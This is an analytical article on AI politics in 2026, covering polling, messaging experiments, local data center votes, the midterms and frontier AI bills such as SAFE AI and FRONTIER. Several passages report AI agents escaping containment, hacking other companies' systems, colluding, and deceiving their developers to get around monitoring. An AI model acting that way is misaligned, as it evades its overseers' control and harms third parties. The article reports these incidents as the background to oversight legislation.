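| AI is advancing too quickly | YouGov, May–June | 71% | 66% |
| AI is developing too fast | Labow, September | 76% | 54% |
| The most powerful AI needs a guaranteed off switch | AI Policy Institute, June | 88% | 83% |
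| AI needs strict regulation | Rutgers University, August | 62% | 57% |

The off-switch figures probably exaggerate support. The AI Policy Institute campaigns for regulation, and it asked people whether they agreed with a statement, a format that tends to draw agreement. Support for government oversight of AI ranged from 59 to 78 percent depending on how the institute asked about it. But the agreement format alone wouldn't explain why support for an off switch was nearly the same in both parties.

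The Associated Press-NORC poll found a similar pattern. Similar shares of Democrats and Republicans gave high priority to human control and to protecting workers, but they differed much more over the environment. A campaign that needs Republican support may therefore find it easier to combine concern about control with concern about jobs than with arguments about water and climate, which would make it look more Democratic.

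The agreement may not last. The gap between the parties on the speed of AI was 5 points in YouGov's survey and 22 points in September, when Trump was arguing against a slowdown. Different pollsters asked those two questions, so the change may be smaller than it looks. Rutgers has a better comparison over time. Between late 2024 and August 2026, the share with confidence in AI to act in the public interest fell from 56 to 44 percent among Democrats and rose from 45 to 56 percent among Republicans. Trump took office between the two surveys, and people may partly be judging AI by what they think of him.

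### Asking people to choose

Many voters who fear an AI catastrophe still rank other issues higher when pollsters make them choose. In The Argument's survey, only 6 percent of voters named AI as one of their top two issues. A quarter of all voters thought AI would probably cause human extinction but didn't include AI in their top two.

Expecting AI to end humanity seems to have had little effect on whether a voter treated AI as a priority. If 27 percent of voters expect extinction and 25 percent expect it but don't rank AI in their top two, only about 2 percent expect it and do rank AI there. That is about a third of the voters who put AI in their top two, not much more than the 27 percent among all voters, though rounding makes the comparison rough.

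Worry about jobs could not have caused this by pushing extinction down a list of AI problems, because AI as a whole was competing with every other political issue. The survey may also undercount people who fear for their jobs, since someone who expects AI to replace them may name the economy instead. *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Linley Sanders, 2026) quotes Ron Theusch, a Minnesota truck driver whose main worry about AI is that it will take jobs, including his own. If a pollster asked him for the country's biggest problem, he might well say "jobs" and never mention AI.

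Power bills are the most common answer when people are asked which of AI's effects concerns them most. RealClearPolling's *Americans See More Risk Than Reward From Artificial Intelligence* describes another Politico poll, in which 29 percent named higher electricity costs as their biggest concern, 24 percent blackouts and 21 percent job losses. All other answers made up about a quarter of the total. In the same poll, support for a local data center fell from 37 to 23 percent if it would add $5 to the monthly power bill.

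Quinnipiac instead asked people to choose between two ways AI could hurt humanity. Fifty-two percent were more concerned about people using AI to do harm, and 33 percent about AI agents doing harm on their own. Populists should find this encouraging, because the larger group sees people as the main problem. But a third of the public is a lot for a danger that sounded like science fiction to most people a few years ago, and many of the 52 percent presumably fear the agents too.

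A low ranking in a public poll doesn't necessarily mean that people think a danger is small, since even experts rank dangers differently depending on the question. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) surveyed 272 experts, who rated the severity of risks within their own field and then chose the three that worried them most out of 24. Overreliance on AI and unsafe use ranked 20th by severity but eighth among the top concerns.

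### An experiment in the other direction

The best-known experimental study on this subject, *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025), tested the complaint from AI's critics on the left that talk of extinction distracts people from harms AI is already causing. Hoes and Gilardi ran three online experiments between February and June 2024 with 10,800 participants, most of them American and 1,500 British.

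Hoes and Gilardi randomly divided participants into four groups. Three groups each read five news headlines with opening lines. One group read about AI as a threat to humanity, another about immediate harms such as bias and misinformation, and the third about AI's benefits. The fourth group read nothing. The researchers had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of The New York Times to keep the style consistent. Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes. In the later experiments, they also rated how likely each outcome was and how much it would matter.

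The extinction headlines raised people's ratings of AI's capability to cause a catastrophe by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and by 0.25 in the third. They did not reliably lower concern about immediate harms. In the second experiment, people who had read about extinction rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale, but the difference just missed statistical significance after the researchers corrected for the number of tests. There was no such drop in the third experiment, which was larger.

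This is good evidence that a few headlines about extinction don't make people stop caring about bias or jobs. It doesn't show whether headlines about jobs make people worry less about extinction. Participants considered immediate harms more likely than existential ones, and weakly held beliefs may be easier to weaken further. The experiments also took place two years before OpenAI's agents got onto the internet by themselves, so participants had no comparable incident to think about.

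Hoes and Gilardi's public data could help answer this question without new participants. One group read only about immediate harms, another read nothing, and everyone rated existential risks. Comparing the two groups' ratings would directly test whether reading about immediate harms reduces concern about existential risks. The article's main text doesn't report this comparison.

They measured only individuals' beliefs. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a research review, says their result is evidence against a simple distraction effect in individuals but leaves open what happens to funding and regulators' attention.

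### Which messages move people

Safety advocates have tested messages too, mostly to find out what gets people to act. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* tested messages on 1,063 people. Messages about jobs and children had the most potential to mobilize them, and messages about existential risk had the least in every demographic group. Two of the paper's four authors work for the Seismic Foundation, which wants the public to demand AI regulation. The other two work for Blue State, an agency, and the Centre for Future Generations, a think tank.

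Their result appeared in November 2025 and may be partly out of date. In July and August 2026, the research firm Engagious held focus groups with conservative men, conservative women, liberal men and liberal women. Participants turned a dial to show how they felt as they listened to a script. The script started with present problems such as jobs, data centers and harm to children, then moved on to catastrophe. According to Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026), the July script used warnings from Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei to support its argument about catastrophe. Liberals found this fairly convincing, but conservatives did not.

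For the August groups, Engagious replaced the executives' warnings with the story of how OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face. Most participants had never heard of it, and many were horrified. Catastrophe now seemed plausible to them. Conservatives also came to accept some regulation, but preferred specific measures, such as an off switch, to "more regulation".

This fits Sanders's order, which is jobs and data centers first and loss of control later. But both scripts began with present problems, so the test can't show that people need to hear about jobs before they will listen to a warning about catastrophe. The August script also admitted that the danger sounded like science fiction, which may have helped. The groups were small, and Engagious doesn't say who paid for them.

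Engagious also found that participants in July supported all six policies it described, including safety tests and an off switch, whether or not they feared a catastrophe. This finding could matter more for an alliance, because if it holds for voters generally, safety advocates don't have to convince everyone about extinction before asking for their support. But voters who don't fear a catastrophe might also be the first to give up these policies in exchange for something else, since they wouldn't think their lives depended on them.

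A much larger experiment found that political statements about AI can make people less willing to act. In *Why Artificial Intelligence is not a Salient Issue*, Battiston, Boffa and colleagues (2026) surveyed 11,418 people in the United States, Germany and Italy in late 2024. Some read an invented politician's optimistic, pessimistic or balanced statement about AI and automation. The pessimistic statement, which warned of lost jobs and worse working conditions, increased support for government action by 6.7 percentage points. The optimistic and balanced statements reduced willingness to sign a petition by about 3 points.

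Battiston and colleagues also found that about 43 percent of participants said they would sign a petition, but about 3 percent did. The study included no message about extinction and none that focused on billionaires. The Province of Bolzano in Italy helped pay for it.

*Perceptions of Artificial Intelligence and Environmental Sustainability* (Brodeur, Cook and Valenta, 2025) reports an experiment with 2,142 Americans in which describing AI as good for the environment lowered support for regulating it. If support for limits on AI depends on anger about energy and water, a company could weaken that support by advertising clean data centers.

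None of these experiments measured whether a message about jobs or billionaires makes people less afraid of losing control. A good one would:

- show randomly chosen groups a message about jobs and power bills, about billionaires, about loss of control, or about something unrelated;
- ask how much each danger worries them, and only then which worries them most;
- let them send one real message to Congress, asking either for lower power bills or for government approval of frontier models;
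- repeat the questions a month later, and report the results by party.

Such a study would need a lot of people because effects in this field are often only a few percentage points. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting a 3-point difference between two groups, researchers need about 4,400 people in each. Four groups would take about 17,500 people, and separate results for Democrats and Republicans would take about 35,000. That would be expensive for a university but would cost far less than the AI industry's super PACs have raised.

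### What politicians spend their time on

Battiston and colleagues also found that AI and automation did not feature prominently in political parties' platforms or social media posts in Europe or the United States. Parties were barely discussing AI in that period, so data centers can't have been taking time away from discussion of loss of control.

Since then, politicians have talked about AI much more, but the evidence on what they emphasize is mostly anecdotal. When Axios asked possible presidential candidates about halting AI, some answered by talking about data centers. Those answers look like crowding out, but a politician who wanted to avoid the question could have changed the subject to China or child safety instead.

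Sanders is a counterexample, since he took on data centers first and superintelligence later. According to Giella, several other lawmakers have introduced bills to require "kill switches" for advanced AI. They did so while voters were approving nearly every local measure to restrict data centers, so the fight over data centers has not kept worries about catastrophe out of Congress.

Voters have left politicians a lot of freedom to choose which AI worries to address. In the Associated Press-NORC poll, 23 percent trusted Democrats more to handle AI, 21 percent trusted Republicans more, and 39 percent trusted neither party to do a good job. Matt Levendusky, a political scientist quoted by the Annenberg Public Policy Center, sees "real potential rewards" for whichever party convinces the public that its approach is right. A party could seek those rewards with a plan for power bills alone, which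 would be easier to explain than a plan for controlling frontier AI.

To find out whether this kind of crowding out is happening, researchers would have to count how often each subject comes up, for example by sorting every hearing, bill, floor speech and campaign ad since 2025 into jobs, energy, children, corporate power and loss of control. Surveys such as *Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI* (Hatz, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025) measure what officials think about AI but not how much time they give it.

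The count would have to include the amount of attention loss of control gets as well as its share of the attention to AI. Suppose a representative spends 10 minutes a month on AI in speeches, one of them on loss of control. After a developer proposes a data center in her district, she spends 30 minutes a month on AI, two of them on loss of control. Loss of control has fallen from 10 percent to 7 percent of her speaking time on AI, but she talks about it twice as much.

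A comparison group is just as important, because the July incident gave every member of Congress a reason to mention loss of control, and a rise in one representative's speeches might have nothing to do with the data center. Researchers could compare representatives whose districts received a data center proposal with similar ones whose districts did not, before and after residents heard about it. If the representatives with a local fight spent fewer minutes on loss of control than the others, data centers would probably be crowding it out, but if they spent more, local anger would be bringing new politicians to the subject.

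## What have the 2026 elections and Congress delivered?

In 2026, voters restricted data centers almost everywhere they voted on them, and gave Democrats control of both chambers of Congress. Neither result has produced a federal law on loss of control. Three serious bills in Congress would let the government block a dangerous AI model, but their sponsors mostly justify them by citing runaway AI agents and expert warnings. Populist pressure probably did more to protect state AI laws from preemption than to make Congress worry about losing control of AI.

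### AI money in the primaries

In the Democratic primaries, safety advocates and progressives were sometimes on opposite sides. Nida Allam, a progressive county commissioner in North Carolina, lost her challenge to Representative Valerie Foushee. Anthropic had given $20 million to Public First Action, a group that supports candidates who favor AI safeguards, and the company's money helped Foushee. A reader who replied to Transformer's article on AI populism predicted that this would leave well-informed progressives "skeptical of Anthropic forever."

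A similar split appeared in California, probably over San Francisco's House seat. Scott Wiener, the state senator behind California's law on frontier AI, ran for it against Saikat Chakrabarti, Ocasio-Cortez's former chief of staff. Wiener's work on that law gave safety advocates a reason to want him in Congress. Transformer described the progressives on the other side of these contests as giving existential risk little weight.

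Alex Bores's campaign for the House in New York could have brought the two groups together. Bores sponsored the state's frontier AI law, and Leading the Future, the pro-AI network of super PACs, made him its first target. The network's backers include the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, so its attacks should have helped Bores with anyone who dislikes AI billionaires. But the same reader knew "plenty of progressives" who had liked Bores while AI money was being spent against him but felt neutral once he began to benefit from Anthropic's money.

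One reader's acquaintances are weak evidence, but the reaction makes sense. Safety advocates care about what a donor is asking Congress to do, so they may welcome a company that asks for regulation, while populists object to any AI company influencing who gets elected to Congress.

Ocasio-Cortez took the populist view in the spring, calling on Democrats to refuse AI industry donations. Around the same time, Anthropic announced AnthroPAC, a political committee that accepts up to $5,000 from each employee. Innovation Council Action, a new group with the blessing of Trump's adviser David Sacks, planned to spend more than $100 million supporting Republicans.

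Her demand would affect AnthroPAC much more than the super PACs, because candidates can return a donation but can't refuse an advertisement that a super PAC runs without asking them. Refusing the money can still show voters where a candidate stands, though the industry could then spend millions against that candidate. Veronica Irwin, who covers AI politics for Transformer, expects AI money in the 2028 election to far exceed what companies and their allies spent in 2026.

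### Forty out of 41

On November 3, voters in ten states decided 41 local ballot measures about data centers and sided against the industry in 40 of them, as Bonatesta (2026) reported in *Voters favored limiting data center development*. All six local votes earlier in the year also went against the industry, bringing the total to 46 out of 47. Thirteen of the 40 November results were rejections of measures that would have helped or endorsed data centers, rather than new restrictions.

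| State | Measures | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Ohio | 21 | Approved 3 full bans, 8 partial bans and 4 other limits; rejected 6 measures favoring data centers |
| Illinois | 7 | Approved 2 advisory statements against data centers; rejected 5 in favor |
| Maine | 4 | Approved 1 partial ban and 3 six-month moratoriums |
| Kansas | 3 | Approved 3 partial bans |
| California | 1 | Approved a full ban |
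| Florida | 1 | Approved a full ban |
| Wisconsin | 1 | Required voter approval for a large project |
| Nevada | 1 | Refused to allow data centers on a tract of land |
| New Jersey | 1 | Rejected an advisory statement in favor |
| North Dakota | 1 | Rejected a review requirement, the industry's only win |

Nine of the 40 results are advisory and have no legal force. The rest vary widely. Perry, Ohio, will require developers of very large data centers to provide financial guarantees to the community to qualify for certain tax breaks. Grove City, Ohio, will hold a public vote on any development that exceeds 50 acres, 20 megawatts of power or 500,000 gallons of water a day. In Wilmington, Ohio, voters rejected four proposals to rezone residential land for industry.

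Some of the partial bans still shut out companies training frontier models. Trapnell (2026), in *Map shows how data center measures fared across 10 states*, names four Ohio towns that banned data centers using more than 25 megawatts. A small data center could still open there, but the Amazon site that Anthropic uses in Indiana is about 44 times that limit. Trapnell also counts five outright bans in Ohio, while Bonatesta counts three, probably because Bonatesta classes a ban with narrow exceptions as partial.

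The 41 places aren't a random sample of the country. Many of the measures reached the ballot because residents had already organized against a project, so a lopsided result is less surprising than it looks. The defeats of measures that favored data centers are harder to explain this way.

The measures are also weak evidence of what voters think of AI itself. *Revolting Against Data Centers, Voters in Nearly 40 Towns Reject Projects* (Mahoney, 2026) links the results to anger over utility costs and pollution, and to a years-long fight by Black environmental organizers. None of these towns limited what a company may do with a model. Clarksville, Arkansas, and Mandan, North Dakota, planned three more votes on data centers in December.

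### State and local pauses

Governors imposed the widest pauses. Gioino reports that Kathy Hochul of New York, a Democrat, froze permits for new hyperscale data centers (the largest kind) for up to a year before the election. Greg Abbott of Texas, a Republican, had halted new grid connections until the state finished an audit. Local moratoriums, such as Denver's and the three new ones in Maine, cover much smaller areas, but more than 100 communities had adopted one by March.

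Most of these pauses give officials time to write better rules for construction. New York's freeze lasts a year at most, and the Texas halt ends with the audit. Companies can also move a blocked project to a town that wants it. If enough large states paused at once, finding another site would get much harder, and the pauses would begin to work like the national moratorium Sanders wants. In late 2026, they were still far from having that effect.

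### Did data centers win the election for Democrats?

Some Democrats campaigned against data centers. Sherrod Brown won back a Senate seat in Ohio after calling his opponent, Jon Husted, "the face of data centers". Abdul El-Sayed, who won Michigan's Senate race, said that "people really effing hate data centers". A month before the vote, Heffernan (2026), in *Trump?*, ranked data centers above Trump, diesel, immigration enforcement and corruption as a source of voters' anger.

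Talking Points Memo's *Backlash Against Data Centers Helped Democrats Win the Midterms* (2026) bases its claim on an August survey of 1,000 adults, in which 76 percent of Democrats, 67 percent of independents and 52 percent of Republicans opposed data centers in their communities. The four researchers who ran the survey are more cautious than the headline, suggesting that Republicans' ties to an unpopular industry "may have contributed" to their losses. A survey from August can't show that anyone changed their vote because of data centers.

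The election results give more reason for doubt. By November 5, Democrats had gained a net 262 seats in state legislatures. Bonatesta notes that they gained 308 in 2018, also a midterm under Trump, long before most voters had heard of AI data centers. The president's party nearly always loses ground in midterms, so a large Democratic gain in 2026 needs no special explanation.

Democrats added seats in 33 states, while only ten states had data center measures in November. North Carolina, Indiana and Missouri, where Democrats gained the most seats, had none. Of the seven states where Democrats took legislative chambers from Republicans, only Wisconsin had a measure.

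This comparison is crude because data centers can be a big issue in a state without being on the ballot, as they were in Michigan. A better test would match precincts near a proposed data center with similar precincts elsewhere and compare how much each moved toward Democrats between 2024 and 2026. If the precincts near proposed sites moved further, Republicans probably lost votes because of data centers.

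Until someone does that work, the most plausible view is that the data center issue helped Democrats in some places but did not cause the national result. It could have decided a close race, and Ohio's is a good example. But Brown had already served three terms in the Senate, and many Ohioans would have voted for him whatever he said about data centers.

Politicians may act on the stronger version of the claim anyway. A new senator who believes the data center issue won the election will want to do something about data centers. Gioino points out that voters asked for lower power bills, which Congress could deliver without regulating AI models.

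### What Congress has on the table

Congress has passed no law on loss of control. But *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, December 4, 2026) counted three serious bills on frontier AI. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up a system for evaluating advanced models, and let the government block dangerous ones. The table compares them with the superintelligence ban that Sanders and Casar proposed in September.

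| Bill | Main sponsors | Power over models | Jobs or data centers | Republican support |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | Sanders and Casar | Bans superintelligence; pauses advanced AI, then licenses it | Not a main subject | None named at the announcement |
| FRONTIER Act (revised) | Rep. Lori Trahan | Can block dangerous models, but sets no binding safety standards | Not a main subject | None formally; a Republican co-led the original |
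| MONITOR Act | Sen. Adam Schiff | Requires approval before release | Not a main subject | None |
| SAFE AI Act (draft) | Reps. Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy and Don Beyer | Sets safety standards and can block release | Not a main subject | Maloy |

None of the four frontier bills, including Sanders's, is mainly about jobs or data centers. Other bills, such as the moratorium and the tax on AI stock, cover the issues that made AI populism popular. This separation makes the frontier bills easier to judge on safety, but households angry about electricity prices have no particular reason to fight for them.

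The SAFE AI Act would do the most to prevent loss of control. It would place government evaluators inside AI companies to test models before they are deployed, even internally. Testing before internal deployment matters because the OpenAI agents that got onto the internet in July 2026 were running inside the company. FRONTIER and MONITOR would leave the testing to independent organizations. SAFE would also make developers liable when their models take unintended actions against other people, which would give companies a financial reason to keep their agents contained.

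Its most unusual provision would let the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the government's AI testing office, make a company set and keep limits on how fast its models' capabilities grow, or on the "inputs" to their development. CAISI could also require human oversight, and Hashim and colleagues think it could in effect ban fully automated AI research. Compute is one of the main inputs, so CAISI could presumably limit how much a company uses for training, which would be much more precise than halting data center construction.

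The biggest problem is the delay. The Commerce Secretary could issue emergency orders to stop a model almost immediately, but most other measures would start only after 18 months. If the compute used to train frontier models keeps growing about fivefold a year, those measures would first apply to frontier models trained with about 11 times as much compute as those that existed when Congress passed the law.

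Schiff's bill would require approval for each release. Hashim and colleagues say this would in effect write the Trump administration's existing approach into law. By October, the administration was running what *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) calls a de facto licensing system for AI models. But it had not published the rules, so outsiders couldn't tell which models they covered. A White House body called the SI Force has also given frontier developers until December 31 to hire outside safety auditors.

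The closest thing to federal control over frontier models comes from a president whom the progressive populists oppose. His rules may be better than nothing, but they are unpublished, so companies and courts can't easily hold the government to them, and he can drop them at any time.

All of these bills will expire when the new Congress meets in January. Schiff introduced MONITOR only on December 3, according to Targeted News Service, so it had no realistic chance of passing before then. Sponsors can reintroduce their bills, and Democrats will control the committees that consider them. The bills will still need some Republican votes in the Senate and Trump's signature.

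Democrats can investigate AI companies much more easily than they can regulate them. Casar wants the companies' chief executives "to testify under oath". Hearings could reveal facts about incidents that companies would rather keep private, and those facts might help a bill pass later. Gioino lists a few smaller bills that already have bipartisan support, including the AI Whistleblower Protection Act, which would protect workers who report AI risks.

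### The laws California and New York already have

Two states passed laws on frontier AI before Sanders proposed any AI bill. California's SB 53, which Wiener wrote, became law in September 2025. New York's RAISE Act, which Bores sponsored, followed in December.

California took a technocratic route. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed Wiener's earlier bill, SB 1047, in 2024, then asked a group of AI experts for recommendations. SB 53 puts those recommendations into law, according to *What They Are Saying*, from Sen. Scott Wiener's office. The law requires the largest AI companies to publish their safety protocols and report the most critical safety incidents, and it protects whistleblowers. SB 53 drops the most disputed parts of SB 1047, such as making developers liable for harm, as the Carnegie Endowment explains.

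New York's legislature passed a stronger version of RAISE in June 2025, which would have barred companies from releasing models that posed certain risks. Hochul signed the law only after negotiating changes that brought it much closer to California's.

These laws rely mostly on disclosure, so they are weaker than any of the new federal bills, but one provision is well suited to loss of control. The state laws count it as a critical safety incident when a model uses deception to get around its developer's controls or monitoring, while a federal draft called the Great American AI Act does not, according to Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*. Such deception is about the earliest warning of a loss of control that anyone could hope for, so a federal law that left it out would miss something important.

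The technocratic route has therefore produced laws, while none of the populists' national bills has become law. But that route also had limits, because both governors insisted on removing the strongest parts of the state bills. Safety advocates had experts on their side but too little public pressure to make either governor accept more.

### From preemption to a minimum standard

Federal bills changed most during 2026 in how they treated these state laws. The Great American AI Act would have overridden them. Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, considered it the best federal framework for frontier AI safety yet proposed, but thought its preemption was so broad that passing it as written would do more harm than good. Gizmodo reported that the consumer group Public Citizen called the bill a "disastrous proposal" that Big Tech was celebrating. The group's complaint was mostly about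 other harms, such as fraud, deepfakes and damage to young people's mental health.

The original FRONTIER Act, from July, preempted state law more narrowly. According to a summary from the Office of Rep. Trahan (2026), states could not impose new substantive obligations on AI developers concerning catastrophic risks from frontier AI. In return, the Commerce Secretary could, in an emergency, order a company to stop using a model, and a company that disobeyed could pay up to $10 million per violation per day. A Senate draft from September, described in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026), also combined federal power to block models with preemption of state laws.

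By December, none of the three main bills overrode stronger state laws. Hashim and colleagues call this "a remarkable shift in what's politically acceptable". Jacobs describes her bill as "a floor – not a ceiling", and Maloy, its Republican sponsor, wants to let Utah write its own safeguards.

The revised bill is better for states that want stronger rules, but it may be harder to pass. Three Republicans and three Democrats sponsored the original FRONTIER Act, according to LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026). Jay Obernolte, the California Republican who led it with Trahan, has not formally joined the revised version, though Trahan says they are still talking.

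### How much credit do the populists deserve?

The bills' sponsors mostly give other reasons for writing them. On July 23, Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced a bill that would require developers of the most powerful AI to be able to slow, suspend or shut it down (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch*, 2026). Baeza Garcia presented the bill as a response to the attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents (*House AI 'Kill Switch' bill unveiled after OpenAI hack*, 2026). A month later, Representative Suhas Subramanyam of Virginia wanted to add language on containing AI models to the FRONTIER Act because of the same incident (Kelley, *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act*, 2026).

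In September, Schiff wrote in *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands* (Schiff, 2026) that researchers were losing control of "rogue collusive AI agents", that AI was advancing much faster than people had assumed, and that he had been hearing about an existential threat for years. When Jacobs, Maloy and Beyer released their outline in November, Beyer cited "recent AI incidents and the growing chorus of warnings from experts". Jacobs complained of models that "break out of test environments and hack other companies' systems" (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026).

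Another bill, the Self-Improving AI Monitoring Act, would have CAISI track how well AI systems can develop their successors. In July, more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies, including some chief executives, signed a statement asking the government to help develop ways to control the pace of automated AI research. Rep. Whitesides's office says the bill "responds directly" to that statement.

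The timing also suggests that incidents and faster AI progress did more than Sanders's campaign to bring about these bills. Sanders had been campaigning on AI since October 2025, but most of the bills appeared in July 2026 or later. Bullock dates the change in Washington to April, when Anthropic announced Mythos, a model with unprecedented hacking abilities. Trump administration officials had spent months dismissing worries about AI and national security, and Sanders is unlikely to have changed their minds.

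The July incident can't explain everything either. Trahan's office had a section-by-section summary of the FRONTIER Act by July 21, and six members from both parties sponsored the bill on July 23. They had probably been negotiating for weeks, which fits Bullock's date better than it fits a sudden reaction to OpenAI's agents.

But legislators have good reason to leave populist pressure out of their explanations, since citing expert warnings sounds better than citing angry voters. Two sponsors wrote more openly about elections in a Transformer opinion series in early December. Moran argued that Republicans who want to win in 2028 should answer voters' worries about AI with safeguards. Trahan argued that Democrats couldn't wait until 2028 to deliver the protections voters were asking for.

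Sanders didn't create all of voters' worries about AI, but he and his allies made it safer for a Democrat to oppose the AI industry. They may also have helped make the bills stronger than the companies wanted. In October, Politico published a draft law that Anthropic had been circulating to lawmakers. *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach* (Hashim, 2026) found the draft much weaker than the FRONTIER Act. Safety advocates attacked it, as did Bores, even though Anthropic's money had supported his campaign. The December bills went further than the draft, but they also followed a Democratic victory, so it's hard to say how much of the difference came from populism.

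The populists' strongest claim to credit is their opposition to preemption. Public Citizen and other progressive groups fought it for reasons that had little to do with loss of control, and they had beaten it in the Senate the year before. They had help from safety lawyers like Bullock and from Republicans who didn't want the federal government overruling their states. Without the progressives, though, safety advocates might well have had to accept preemption in exchange for a federal law.

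Without the uproar over data centers, Congress would probably still have bills about dangerous models, because Mythos and the July incident would have frightened lawmakers anyway. Those bills might have been friendlier to the industry and might have overridden state laws. If the uproar had come without Mythos and the July incident, Congress would more likely be working on power bills. Subramanyam's response supports the first part of this guess. His district includes Loudoun County, Virginia, which has one of the largest concentrations of data centers in the world, so he had plenty of local reasons to talk about power lines, but he asked for rules on containment after AI agents had escaped.

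Since the election, at least one Democrat has called for restricting AI development itself, not only data centers. Representative Yassamin Ansari of Arizona wrote that her party's agenda "on day 1 needs to be a pause on advanced AI development".
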